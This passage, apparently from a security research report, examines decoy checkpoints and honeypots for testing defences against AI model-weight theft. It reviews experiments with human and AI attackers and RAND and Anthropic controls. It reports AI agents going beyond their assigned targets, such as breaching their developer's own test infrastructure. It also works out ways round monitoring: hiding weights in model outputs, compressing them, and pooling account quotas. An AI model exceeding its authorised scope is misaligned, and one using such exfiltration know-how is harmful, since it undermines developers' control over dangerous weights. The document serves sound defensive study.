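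The 47 Honeyquest participants were 35 security professionals and 12 hacking competition players, mostly graduate students. All knew that some screens contained traps. They gave 3,669 answers, typically taking about 19 seconds each. When bait was present, they chose to attack it in 37% of answers and recognised it as a trap in 15%. They chose to attack real weaknesses in 44% of answers.

These rates probably overstate how tempting the bait was. Participants also found something to attack in 44% of their answers to ordinary screens, and some said afterwards that they thought it better to mark too much than too little. They faced no penalty for a wrong mark, whereas an intruder who opens the wrong file may lose access to the whole network.

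The comparisons between file names are more useful, since the same people judged all of them under the same conditions. Participants chose to attack a fake `backup.tar.gz` in 61% of answers. They chose to attack `passwords.txt` in 46% and marked it as a trap in 49%. Genuine files with dull names also attracted attacks. Participants marked `.bash_history`, which records the commands a user has typed, as a target 151 times and never as a trap. Nobody tested checkpoint names, but NVIDIA's `super_secret_model.pkl` looks more like `passwords.txt` than like a backup.

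Kahlhofer and colleagues also tested whether bait draws people away from real weaknesses. They added bait to copies of screens that contained a weakness and showed the same people both versions at different points. Participants marked the weakness in 87 of 216 cases without bait and in 68 with it, a drop of 22%. Only two of the five kinds of bait had a statistically significant effect on their own. Both were fake website headers, and the weaknesses people overlooked were outdated versions of web software.

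When participants marked bait along with other lines, they marked the bait first in 36% of cases. Kahlhofer and colleagues compare this with 50% and conclude that people clearly did not go for the bait first. But 50% is the right benchmark only for someone who marks two lines. Someone who marks three lines in random order, one of them bait, will mark the bait first a third of the time, so 36% may be close to chance.

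Honeyquest had no group that was unaware of the traps, so it can't show the effect of a warning. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with AI models instead of people.

### Bankers choosing from a list

The loan experiment that Landsborough and colleagues recount tested insiders and was first reported in *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (Shabtai and colleagues, 2016). Students played bankers, and when 20% of the loan applications were fake, the experimenters detected every loan the students diverted for extra commission. According to a blog post about the paper, *Honeytokens to detect, prevent, and remediate insider threats* (2016), only four of the 173 participants escaped detection altogether, and fakes worked less well when they made up 10% of the list.

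Repetition explains much of this success. If someone misuses m records chosen at random from a list in which a share f is fake, the chance of hitting at least one fake is

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − f)^m

If 20% of the applications are fake, a banker who diverts one loan has a 20% chance of picking a fake, and one who diverts ten has an 89% chance of picking at least one. If 10% are fake, the chance over ten diversions is 65%. The real chances were probably higher, because the fake applications promised large commissions and a greedy banker would have preferred them.

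A thief may need to steal only one checkpoint. If the thief picks it at random, the developer would have to make about eight of every nine checkpoints fake to have an 89% chance of catching the theft.

The bankers also came across the fakes differently from the attackers in Tularosa. They already had the list and permission to work with it, so only their choices could reveal them. An intruder who doesn't know what is on a network has to search it, and the search itself can set off alerts. Decoys offer little protection against an engineer who loads the real checkpoint every day, because that engineer, unlike the bankers or an intruder, already knows where it is and doesn't need to search or guess.

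Shabtai and colleagues also told some users beforehand that the database contained monitored fakes, and were surprised that these users behaved no differently. This is consistent with Tularosa, where the warning changed how people searched, because the bankers had nothing to search for. Shabtai and colleagues also found that users had difficulty telling the fakes from real records, so knowing about the fakes gave a banker no obvious way to cheat safely. The bankers were students playing a role, with no job to lose, and a warning might deter real employees more.

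### Briefing testers who steal a decoy

None of these experiments used model weights as a target, and none compared testers who knew their target was fake with testers who thought it was real. So the worry that testers will be bolder with a decoy checkpoint is an inference, though a reasonable one, because a tester who makes too much noise risks an awkward report, while a thief risks prison or the loss of months of work. Ferguson-Walter thinks the short time limit in Tularosa probably made many participants more aggressive or less careful, and notes that they faced no repercussions for being noisy. But all four groups worked under these conditions, so there was no comparison group for measuring their effect.

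Time pressure could strongly affect a test of weight theft. More than half of the Tularosa participants said their usual jobs last a week or more, and a theft slowed by a cap on outgoing data could take several weeks. Testers with a one-week contract would have to rush or stop early. Catching testers who rushed wouldn't show the developer whether it would catch a patient thief.

On a network with decoys, professionals who had been warned about decoys reached them sooner and aimed Metasploit at more of them than those who had not been warned. Testers who suspect tripwires around a decoy checkpoint may behave in the same way, though nobody has tested this with files in a storage system. They could trigger alerts that an unsuspecting thief would not, which would make the defences look better than they are unless the real thief would be suspicious too. The controllers should therefore decide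 what the imagined thief knows and tell the testers exactly that. For example, an outsider might have read that the developer uses honeypots, while a corrupt member of the security staff might have the full list.

The controllers also can't rely on the testers' own impressions. In Tularosa, people who faced decoys without a warning were as likely to call the network secure as insecure in their final reports. Their network contained the same 50 real machines, with the same flaws, as the network without decoys, where one participant reported taking over every machine in the company's domain. A developer that surrounds its real systems with decoys could get a similarly reassuring report because its testers spent their time on the fakes. The controllers could use the logs to check how much of the testers' effort reached real systems.

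A developer that hires two red teams and briefs them differently is unlikely to learn how much the briefing matters. The Tularosa experiment had 63 professionals on networks without decoys, which was too few to determine whether a one-sentence warning had slowed them down.

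## AI attackers and decoys in the experiments of 2026

An AI agent, a language model that can run commands and act on the results, can attack the same test network hundreds of times for a few dollars a run. Experiments with AI attackers can therefore be much larger than the Tularosa study, and several appeared in 2026. They show that unprepared models often take the bait. Their results differ on whether decoys keep an AI attacker away from real targets or only reveal its presence. None used model weights as bait.

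### Recognising a trap and attacking it anyway

The Honeyquest questionnaire was easy to repeat with AI models because it needs no network. In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) summarise their paper *Honeyquest for LLMs*, which tested 21 models from 10 providers on the same 174 screens. The models gave 10,962 answers, or three per model for each screen. They attacked the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The most resistant model, Kimi K2 Thinking, attacked 61% of the bait, and four models attacked 92%.

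Obvious bait worked especially well on models. Depending on the item, they attacked conspicuous passwords and keys 83% to 100% of the time, while people recognised the same items as traps 46% to 66% of the time. A file called `super_secret_model.pkl` may therefore deter an unprepared model less than it would a person.

The models often identified the trap in their written reasoning before acting. When they did, they attacked it in 73.4% of cases and avoided it in 20%, which Prinos and colleagues call the recognition–action gap. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and took 73% of the bait, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised them in only 10% and took 68%. Across the 21 models, recognising traps was almost unrelated to avoiding them (rank correlation 0.08).

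The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. In one published example, Kimi K2.5 correctly identifies two lines as bait, then attacks a third bait line that it mistakes for a real server. If many of the counted cases are like this, the models attacked lines they had identified as bait less often than 73.4% implies. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 notes that an ancient software version might belong to a honeypot but decides it is worth probing, which is reasonable when a probe has no downside.

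Each model in the questionnaire had a single turn and a fixed prompt, with no tools or memory, as hrbrmstrMD (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*. A model could therefore mark every promising line without losing time or access, or risking detection. The models attacked real weaknesses 77.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as they attacked bait, so they may have marked anything that stood out. The white paper does not give the rate for harmless lines, which would show how indiscriminate the models were.

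In a live attack, the agent has to find a decoy before it can take it. It then spends part of its budget on the decoy, sees whether the attempt worked, and can leave once it has what it was looking for. The marks a model makes on a page can show what catches its attention, but they are weak evidence of what an agent will do over an hour inside a network.

A similar gap appears in live attacks, though less often. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX writes a report after each attack. In 10 reports it called some item a decoy or trap, but in five of those it presented another planted secret as genuine. In one attack, ARTEX identified an administrator's password as a decoy because the login failed, then reported a planted key from the same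 file as genuine.

Claude Opus 4.8 attacked the same applications and never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs with decoys, although it had taken 73% of the bait in the questionnaire. Submitting a secret as the answer to a task takes more commitment than marking a line, and both attackers were instructed to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to check them. Even so, nobody could have predicted from the questionnaire score that Opus 4.8 would submit no planted secrets.

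### What preparation changes

The best-known figures on prepared attackers come from *Rouxii*, by Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark. Rouxii is an agent that scans a machine and labels each service on it as real or a honeypot. Cordeiro and colleagues ran it with three open-weight models on 11 arrangements of real and fake services, twelve times each. They did this with an ordinary prompt and again with a prompt about honeypots, keeping everything else the same. The models correctly labelled 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19%) with the ordinary prompt and 979 (97%) with the honeypot prompt.

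These percentages measure correct labels, not how often an attack succeeded or how often the agent avoided a trap. Besides telling the models to think about deception, the second prompt listed known signs of the particular honeypot programs in the test, explained what they meant and gave a rule for classifying them. The scans found such signs almost every time in both groups, but the unprepared models rarely understood them. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that framing, rather than evidence, limits detection, but it would be more exact to say that the models lacked knowledge that the prompt provided.

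The jump from 19% to 97% also overstates the improvement. Of the 1,008 honeypots, 864 imitated industrial equipment or its web page, and the test included no real industrial equipment. A model that called every industrial service fake would have been right all 864 times. The other 144 honeypots imitated SSH, a common service for logging in to a computer remotely, and the test did include real SSH services. Correct labels for the SSH honeypots rose from 98 of 144 (68%) to 141 of 144 (98%), and false alarms on the real service fell from 7 to 1 in 142 verdicts. Preparation helped, but the unprepared models were already fairly good at recognising fake SSH services.

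Prepared agents did not always avoid the honeypots they recognised. After a reminder that honeypots were present, the prepared models changed their next step from attack to avoidance for 40.1% of targets, compared with 23.0% for the unprepared models. But when Rouxii offered its models the option of sabotaging a honeypot they had found, the prepared models accepted 99% of the time. Sabotaging a decoy requires touching it, which would usually reveal the agent if the decoy has an alarm. Whether a prepared attacker stays hidden therefore depends on both how well it spots decoys and what its operator tells it to do about them.

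An attacker can also build preparation for decoys into the way an agent picks its targets. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates how likely each machine is to be genuine before connecting. It checks again once inside and drops suspicious machines to save its budget. The test pool held 12 genuine machines and 8 honeypots, and the network treated the two kinds differently, which made them easier to tell apart. Both this agent and Rouxii exploit flaws in widely used honeypot software. A developer's own decoy checkpoints would have no published list of flaws, but a thief who learned how the developer makes them could put that knowledge into a prompt just as easily.

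A vague warning seems to have the opposite effect. Tracebit, which sells canaries, attacked a test cloud with ten models and found that agents were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes if their instructions mentioned possible deception. In *Context bombs*, a post on the company's blog, Cox (2026) adds that defenders can't use this because they don't write the attacker's prompt. Tracebit reports that OpenAI researchers nonetheless recommended honeytokens at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, arguing that uncertainty slows an attacking agent down.

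The pattern matches the results from Tularosa and its pilot, where a general warning slowed people down but detailed knowledge of the decoys helped them.

### Whether decoys protect the real target

In the original Honeyquest, bait led people to mark 22% fewer real weaknesses. AI models marked 9.9% more when bait was present, but the increase was not statistically significant. Prinos and colleagues conclude that decoys can reveal an AI attacker but won't draw it away from real targets, because it attacks both.

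In a small live experiment reported in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a model with 9.7 billion weights attacked a mock data service that leaked a working key by mistake. The model found the key and, having no reason to explore further, ignored every decoy nearby and exported the protected records in six requests. It did the same in both arrangements of decoys, each of which was run once.

Ghifiardi then ran a larger experiment with a smaller model, with 20 runs under each of three conditions. The model stole the records in all 20 runs when the service leaked the key and in none when the leak was closed. When a fake key replaced the leaked one, the model stole nothing, and in 19 of the 20 runs it used the fake key and the service cut it off. Ghifiardi infers that closing the leak prevented the thefts and the decoy added only detection. But closing the leak alone had already reduced thefts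 to zero, so the experiment couldn't have shown any further protection from the decoy.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports much larger effects. Seven models attacked a test account on Amazon's cloud in 773 runs. Each started with few permissions and had two hours to read protected data, run code or gain more privileges. Ordinary canaries, which might have alerted defenders, were in place from the start, but 70 of the 71 runs without further traps still reached at least one objective.

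Tracebit then added nine more kinds of trap, separately and together. One was a fake report of an earlier security test that labelled real targets as canaries. For four models (GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek), the fake report cut the number of runs that reached an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. With all nine kinds of trap in place, none of the 40 runs reached an objective.

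The choice of models makes the result look better, because these are the four that the full set of traps stopped completely. The other three still reached an objective in 13 of 30 runs against all nine traps, and OpenAI's Astra did so in 8 of 10. Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models have been harder to deceive. The same trend may appear in the questionnaire, where the share of bait taken fell from 92% to 77% to 73% over three successive versions of Claude Opus.

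Other traps delayed agents without stopping them. One used several stages of encryption to draw agents into breaking codes. The model GLM 5.3 took an average of 31 minutes instead of 4 to reach its first objective, but reached it in all ten runs. Such a delay protects the target only if someone uses the time to respond.

The Gingerbread House study, by Roh and colleagues at Soongsil University in South Korea, used decoys to protect web applications. Before an attack, an AI model reads the application's source code, predicts its weak points and plans fake pages and credentials. When a visitor uses a fake credential, opens a fake page or attacks a predicted weak point, a router starts sending all of that visitor's requests to an isolated copy of the application, where the attacker continues.

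Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without the defence and in 5 with it. ARTEX went from 20 of 40 to none, and from 15 of 20 to none on new tasks not used in designing the defence. Only 31 of ARTEX's 40 defended runs in the first set were valid, but they included 15 tasks it had solved without the defence. On those 15 tasks, the router typically identified ARTEX within half a minute, after about six requests.

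ARTEX's attacks still worked against the copy in 26 of its 51 valid runs with the basic version of the defence. The decoys had identified ARTEX so that the router could send it to the copy, but they had not persuaded it to leave the real application alone. Roh and colleagues did not test a router that simply blocks the same visitors, which might protect the application equally well. Unlike blocking, however, the copy can feed the attacker false results. Across the basic version and a more elaborate one, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, 20 times without any working attack.

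| Experiment | Attacker's task | What the decoys did | Success against real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prinos and colleagues | Mark lines of text | Offered something else to attack | No significant change |
| Ghifiardi, first experiment | Steal records from a mock service | Sat beside a leaked key | Both runs succeeded |
| Ghifiardi, second experiment | Steal records from a mock service | Replaced the leaked key | None of 20, the same as with the leak closed |
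| Tracebit, fake report | Attack a cloud account | Made real targets look like canaries | Fell from 39 to 2 of 40 for four models |
| Roh and colleagues, ARTEX | Attack a web application | Identified the attacker for the router | Fell from 20 to 0 of 40 |

Summaries of the results conflict more than the results themselves, because the word "decoy" covers different things. When bait sits beside a real target, an agent that can attack both has little reason to choose between them. Such bait may still divert some attacks. Roh and colleagues cite AgentTrap, which put fake targets beside the real one and cut successful attacks from 95.8% to 79.2%. The largest reductions came in experiments where the defender made the agent doubt the real target or controlled where the agent's requests went.

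Differences in prompts affect some of these defences more than others. Roh and colleagues told their attackers to distrust shortcuts, but the router still caught most of them, because once an agent has touched a trap, the router works regardless of what the agent believes. The fake report works only if the agent believes it, so it would probably be much less effective against an agent told to check such claims. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of defence with the same models and prompts. According to hrbrmstrMD, Prinos and colleagues call for follow-up work on why their results differ from Tracebit's.

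Commercial interests are another reason to want independent repeats. Tracebit is building its new traps into its product, and has called AI attackers an "existential threat" to a company like itself. Prinos, Brush and Denton work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the security-testing product NodeZero. Both companies gain if customers believe that deception works on AI. The other experiments come from universities and, in Ghifiardi's case, an independent researcher. Roh and colleagues' results make it more plausible that deception can protect real targets, but they don't confirm the effect of the fake report.

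The evidence that decoys can reveal AI attackers is stronger, though much of it comes from Tracebit. Its study covered 951 runs across ten models. In 95.9% of the runs that compromised the account, a canary raised an alert before the attacker's first critical action, typically eight minutes before (Brucato, 2026, *Webinar*). That leaves little time to save a cloud account but could be enough to save a large checkpoint, because copying two terabytes takes 33 minutes even at a gigabyte per second.

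In the experiment described in *Context Bombs* (2026), Tracebit told agents to explore the whole account and do as much as they could. These instructions may have made the agents more likely to trigger its canaries than a thief who wants one file and doesn't need to do either.

Legitimate AI agents can set off decoys too. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, one such agent had a valid key in its instructions but found the fake key, used it instead and lost its access. A decoy checkpoint would probably cause similar false alarms for a developer whose own agents search through checkpoints for research.

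### AI agents as testers

Measuring a decoy's flatness would take about 80 test runs, which AI agents make affordable. Runs with Astra and no extra traps cost Tracebit an average of $5.55 each in model fees, so 80 would cost about $440, plus the cloud bill. Real thieves will have the same tools, and Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that by April 2026 agents had made attack skills available to people without special expertise.

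Running one model 80 times with one prompt tests only one attacker. If an unprepared agent takes the decoy in 78 of those runs, the developer has a good estimate of how often that agent is fooled but almost no information about a prepared one. The developer would learn more by telling some agents nothing about decoys, giving some a general warning, and giving others a description of how it makes its decoys. It should report the results for each group separately, because an average would hide the results for the group most like a serious thief.

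The runs also have to be independent of one another. ARTEX kept a database between tasks, and in 147 of 176 recorded runs its tools returned records from other tasks. The software's container names also distinguished the copy from the original, and an attacker that could run code had access to them in seven runs. An agent with notes from an earlier attempt could similarly know which checkpoint is fake before it starts.

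Commercial models sometimes refuse to attack, which complicates exercises. Tracebit exploited this by planting short texts on forbidden subjects, which it calls context bombs. Across five models, a single context bomb cut the share of runs that gained full administrator access from 57% to 5%. A thief may use a model without such safeguards, and Tracebit had not compared any when it published the result. Controllers of an exercise should therefore count refusals separately from attacks that the defences stopped. In its October experiment, Tracebit left refusals out. Safeguards also limit which models can serve as testers. In July, Tracebit could not test Anthropic's Fable because the model's safeguards blocked the work completely.

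These experiments also haven't tested the slow part of a weight theft, which is transferring the weights out. Tracebit's agents had two hours, and ARTEX had 20 to 25 minutes. Testing a limit on outgoing data would mean keeping an agent working, or at least keeping its transfer going, for days or weeks. An agent that can run code could examine a checkpoint's header and sample its weights before deciding whether to copy it, but nobody has measured how often agents do this unprompted.

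An agent may also go beyond its target. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the infrastructure behind the company's own cybersecurity tests in May 2026, weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic has described incidents in which Claude misbehaved during a cyberattack it had been told to carry out, and says that those runs lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. An agent told to steal a decoy could take the real weights if it found a way to them, and instructing it not to is a weak protection.

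A developer could cut the agents off from the real weights entirely, but then the exercise would no longer test the routes to those weights. The developer could instead use the router from the Gingerbread House, which would let the agents follow a real route to the real checkpoint and have the storage system give them the decoy at the last step. The controllers know which accounts the agents start with, so the system would not need to detect an attack first, but it would still have to keep track of the agents as they moved. Roh and colleagues regard the ability to do this as the most vulnerable assumption in their design, which never had to distinguish between visitors. An agent that took over an employee's account, as attackers often do, could avoid the switch and copy the real file.

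## A theft test against the controls AI developers have published

Documents from Anthropic and RAND describe the controls around real weights in enough detail to plan a theft test on paper, but they do not specify what the testers should steal.

### What Anthropic and RAND have published

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) listed the security measures the company intended to have in place before training a considerably more dangerous model. They included effective honeypots, a red team with ongoing access to the company's designs and code, and interfaces that let staff use the weights without downloading them.

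Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new controls and describes some of them. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, but it calls these limits preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. Red teams simulate attacks to find gaps. The report covers the company's honeypots in one sentence, without specifying whether any of them imitates a checkpoint.

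Anthropic wants these protections to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It excludes both employees who can already request access to the weights and states that specifically target the company. The standard therefore covers a test in which someone plays a criminal with an engineer's stolen account, but not one in which they play the engineer. A developer could reasonably run both tests, but only failing the first would contradict what Anthropic has said.

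Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, covers risk reports, what the company may redact from them, and external review. According to its update notes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies, has been able to request an external review since April. A risk report would be a natural place to publish the result of a theft exercise, even with the details removed.

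RAND comes closest to describing decoy weights. For its third security level, it suggests a honeypot, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee can use, with an alert if anyone opens the files. It adds that many experts think honeypots are ineffective.

RAND's fourth security level includes two kinds of exfiltration test. The automated kind, sometimes called blue-dye testing, runs a program inside the protected environment that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. In the manual kind, a team starts on the server that holds the weights and looks for unexpected ways to get information out. RAND does not name a target file for either test. A blue-dye program that gets one message out reveals a leak, but one that may be far too small to carry a checkpoint.

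*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US government fund regular red-team attacks on leading AI companies, modeled on Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team attacked military networks with publicly available tools. The proposal is about tampering with models, which requires permission to change files. Stealing a model only requires permission to read them, so a company could pass such an exercise and still be easy to steal from.

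### How much data may leave

RAND gives example figures for limits on outgoing data. At the third level, researchers may run any code on the weights if the environment releases less than 1% of the weights' size per year. At the fourth, hardware limits all connections together to about 5% a year. For a two-terabyte model, 5% is 100 gigabytes, so a full copy would take 20 years. The fifth level allows up to 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network, six times the fourth-level limit for that model, but several people must review anything that leaves.

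A thief may not need the full copy. Models often work well with four bits per weight instead of 16, which reduces two terabytes of weights to 500 gigabytes. Many large models also consist of partly separate components, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the reduced copy is 125 gigabytes, which would take only 15 months to steal under the 5% limit. RAND therefore advises developers to assume the weights are at least ten times smaller than they look. This would lower the limit to 10 gigabytes a year, and the same theft would take more than 12 years.

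One of RAND's examples has a loophole. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month and capping the number of accounts, say at 50. One dishonest researcher would need more than ten years to remove 125 gigabytes, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in two and a half months. Together, the quotas would allow 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of a two-terabyte model, although RAND suggests a total limit of 1% in the same passage. Testers with a single account would miss this problem because they would find the quota almost impossible to beat.

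Limits of this kind work because weights are large. In a later report, RAND points out that a developer's algorithmic insights can leak through conversations or a visible screen, so even a perfect result in a weight-theft test would not show whether those insights are protected.

### Three places for the decoy

A hypothetical developer has a two-terabyte model. It keeps an encrypted copy in a model registry, the catalogue from which staff and servers fetch checkpoints. It loads another copy onto inference machines, which answer customers' requests, and stores a third as a backup. The controllers could put a decoy in an unused folder, in the registry, or on inference machines. The table shows which controls the testers would encounter in each location.

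| Control | Unused folder | Model registry | Live inference machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person's approval | No | Yes | Only if the testers request access to the machine |
| Storage permissions | Only the folder's own | Yes | No, because the machine has already fetched the file |
| Decryption | No, unless the decoy has the same encryption | Yes | No, because the machine has already decrypted the weights |
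| Protection of weights in memory | No | No | Yes |
| Limits on outgoing data | Only if the folder is behind the same limits | Yes | Yes, along with any checks on the model's responses |

The decoy in the folder is close to RAND's honeypot, and it makes a poor exercise target, partly because it might be removed before the exercise. At the second security level, RAND suggests that developers regularly search their networks for copies of the weights stored against the rules. A decoy labelled as the flagship model would look like such a copy, so developers could find it before the testers do.

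The registry decoy tests the most controls, but the approval step needs care. At its third level, RAND calls for several people to approve any copying of the full weights, including a senior figure such as the chief information security officer. That officer is also likely to be one of the few people who know about the exercise, so their decision wouldn't show how they would treat a thief's request. The controllers could have a deputy who doesn't know about the exercise handle approvals for a few weeks, as might happen during a holiday.

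Path coverage depends on where the testers start as well as where the decoy is. Anthropic lists six attack vectors. Four are ways in: employees' devices, suppliers' software, physical attacks on offices, and cloud services. The other two, gaining extra permissions and moving the data out, come later in an attack. With four ways in and three places that hold the real weights, the hypothetical developer has 12 routes to consider.

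Testers who start with an employee's laptop and take the decoy from the registry cover one of the 12 routes. Taking the same decoy from each of the four ways in would cover four. Repeating all four attempts with a decoy on the inference machines would bring the total to eight, leaving the four routes to the backup untested. The folder decoy covers none of the 12 because no real weights are stored there. Stealing it might still reveal a weak laptop or a gap in the limits on outgoing data, since routes to the real weights share those parts.

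Some routes are more likely than others, but a simple count treats them all equally. RAND's experts estimated that an attacker in the second most capable of its five categories has a 60% to 80% chance of getting help from an insider at a typical target through bribery or similar means. The 12 routes don't include a willing insider. Covering eight of 12 therefore means little unless the developer states which routes it counted and which kinds of attacker it left out.

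### Decoys on machines that serve customers

A thief who controls an inference machine can try to take the weights from its memory, where they are normally unencrypted. RAND's experts favoured confidential computing as the defence. Special hardware shields the weights from the rest of the machine and runs only approved code, which may output only the model's responses. To test this defence, the developer has to load the decoy into the same kind of hardware and run the same code as for the real weights.

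A decoy made of random numbers would produce unreadable output, and RAND's third level includes an alert for large amounts of it. That alert could expose the decoy before the testers arrive, so the decoy has to be a working model, such as an older one.

A working model also has drawbacks. *InferD* (2026), a paper on a honeypot that imitates AI servers, gives three reasons for not putting a real model behind it: running one costs money, makes response times vary in a way that an attacker can measure, and gives the attacker a model to manipulate. Manipulation is a smaller worry with authorised testers, but the expense remains. At $2 an hour for each of the 25 chips that a two-terabyte model needs, running the decoy would cost $15,000 for 12.5 days or $240,000 for 200 days.

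The thief also has to get the weights out of the developer's systems. One way is to hide them in the model's ordinary responses, for example through small changes in word choice. Rinberg and colleagues developed a check for this called inference verification. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. The developer logs every request and response with its seed. A separate, isolated server then takes a random sample of the logs and checks whether a trusted copy of the model would have chosen the same tokens.

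In about 98% of cases, only one token is consistent with the seed. In the rest, tiny rounding differences between chips can change which token is chosen, and a thief can hide data in those choices. On a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues found that their check left a thief less than 0.5% of the original capacity. A theft that would take a day without the check would take more than 200 with it.

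That estimate assumes the weights can't be compressed. If a thief can shrink them 16-fold, it falls from 200 days to 12.5. The false alarm rate is also unclear, because the paper gives it as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. At the higher rate, the security team could have a hundred times as many alerts to review, and software bugs would add more.

If the developer serves an older model under the flagship's name as a decoy, inference verification will produce false signs of theft, because the verification server compares the decoy's answers with the flagship's and finds mismatches everywhere. The controllers can give the server a copy of the decoy to compare with instead, but then whoever runs the server may learn about the exercise.

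Testers can avoid the problem because testing this control doesn't require decoy weights. Rinberg and colleagues represent the stolen model as a random string of bits in their analysis. Testers could likewise hide random bits in the real model's responses to their own test accounts and measure how many get through before someone notices. The verification server also needs protection, since it holds another copy of the real weights. Adding it to the hypothetical developer's three storage places raises the number of routes from 12 to 16 and lowers the coverage of the two decoys from two thirds to half.

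### How file size changes the result

Brown and colleagues provide a formula for how long a theft through a model's responses takes, in days:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, and c is the fraction left after compression, such as 1/16. E is the data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each response that can carry hidden data. If the defenders have the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, a theft lasting T days goes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

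In the main example, a thief uses 200,000 accounts to steal a 3.6-terabyte model. If each account receives ten pages of text a day and a tenth of that text can carry hidden data, the thief gets 0.6 gigabytes a day and needs more than 16 years. Compressing the model 32-fold cuts this to about six months. If each account also receives one image a day, stealing the compressed model takes less than four days. A developer that adds image generation to a text product could therefore make an earlier test result obsolete without changing any security control.

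The evidence for extreme compression is mixed. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which they call 16-fold although it is closer to 14-fold. After further training on a billion tokens, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when compressed to 1.52 bits per weight, but its further training used only 50 million tokens.

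Brown and colleagues expect larger models to compress better, based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, but they did not run full performance tests on the largest model they compressed. A 16-fold reduction is still a sensible assumption for planning a test. RAND's two discounts, for fewer bits and a partial copy, multiply to the same figure, and a serious thief can afford plenty of training to repair the compressed model. Developers can't easily prevent compression. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist it, the cost of compressing the model rose by only 3% to 10%.

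Suppose testers can move 10 gigabytes a day out of the hypothetical developer's network. This rate replaces E × N × s in the formula. The table shows how often they would finish before anyone caught them, for three assumed daily chances of detection.

| What the testers move | Time needed | Escape at 5% a day | Escape at 1% a day | Escape at 0.1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint, 2 TB | 200 days | 0.004% | 13% | 82% |
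| Checkpoint compressed 16-fold, 125 GB | 12.5 days | 53% | 88% | 99% |
| Small decoy, 5 GB | Half a day | 97% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

If monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting a theft each day, a thief taking the uncompressed checkpoint would escape detection about once in 28,500 attempts, while testers taking a five-gigabyte decoy would almost always escape it. Even with a 50% daily chance of detection, the testers would get the decoy out unnoticed 71% of the time. A developer that concluded from the small decoy that its monitoring was useless would be badly wrong.

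The error is largest for developers with good monitoring. At the detection rate Brown and colleagues assume, 0.1% a day, defenders rarely catch anyone, so file size makes little difference.

A full-size decoy can instead make the defenses look stronger than they are. If the testers send all two terabytes uncompressed, the defenders will almost certainly catch them, but a thief who compressed the file would escape 53% of the time. The testers should therefore move as much data as a competent thief would, which here is 125 gigabytes. They should also compress the file on the developer's machines, because Brown and colleagues note that the defenders might detect the computing this requires. The decoy can be made of random numbers, which the testers can store in as few bits as they like, though nobody can then check whether a real model would still have worked after the same compression.

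The formula assumes that the daily chance of detection stays the same however fast the thief works, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. At 20 gigabytes a day, the compressed theft would take just over six days. That speed is better for the thief only if the daily chance of detection stays below about 10%. The controllers could let the testers choose their own speed, since a real thief would also have to guess how speed affects detection.

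### When any touch stands out

A canary can make the defences look stronger than they are, because any contact with it stands out, while a thief's read of the real weights is one among many. As an invented example, suppose that training jobs, servers and researchers read the real checkpoint 200 times a day. The monitoring software wrongly flags 5% of these reads, which gives the analysts ten false alerts a day. It flags a thief's read 60% of the time. The analysts are used to false alerts and recognise only half of the true ones, so they catch 30% of thieves at this stage. Now suppose that reading the canary always raises an alert, that false alerts occur about once a month, and that the analysts respond correctly 95% of the time. An exercise with the canary would give a detection rate of 95%, more than three times the 30% for the real weights.

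The size error and the canary error can occur together. Suppose that defenders have one chance to notice the read and then a 5% chance each day of noticing the transfer, and that these chances are independent. The same defences would stop 63% of thieves who took a compressed copy of the real weights, but 95% of attempts in an exercise with a five-gigabyte canary. They would stop 32% of attempts if the exercise used a five-gigabyte decoy with no alarm of its own and the same background traffic as the real weights.

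For alert equivalence, a decoy must trigger the same alerts as the real weights, about as often. A theft from the hypothetical registry could produce four alerts: an approval request, an unusual read, the use of a decryption key, and a large outgoing transfer. A full-size canary in an unused folder might trigger only the last of these, and it adds an alarm of its own. A registry decoy that nobody normally uses can trigger all four, but the unusual-read alert is almost certain to go off because any read of an unused file is unusual. The developer can check how often each alert occurs by comparing the decoy and the real weights side by side, as laboratories do with explosive simulants.

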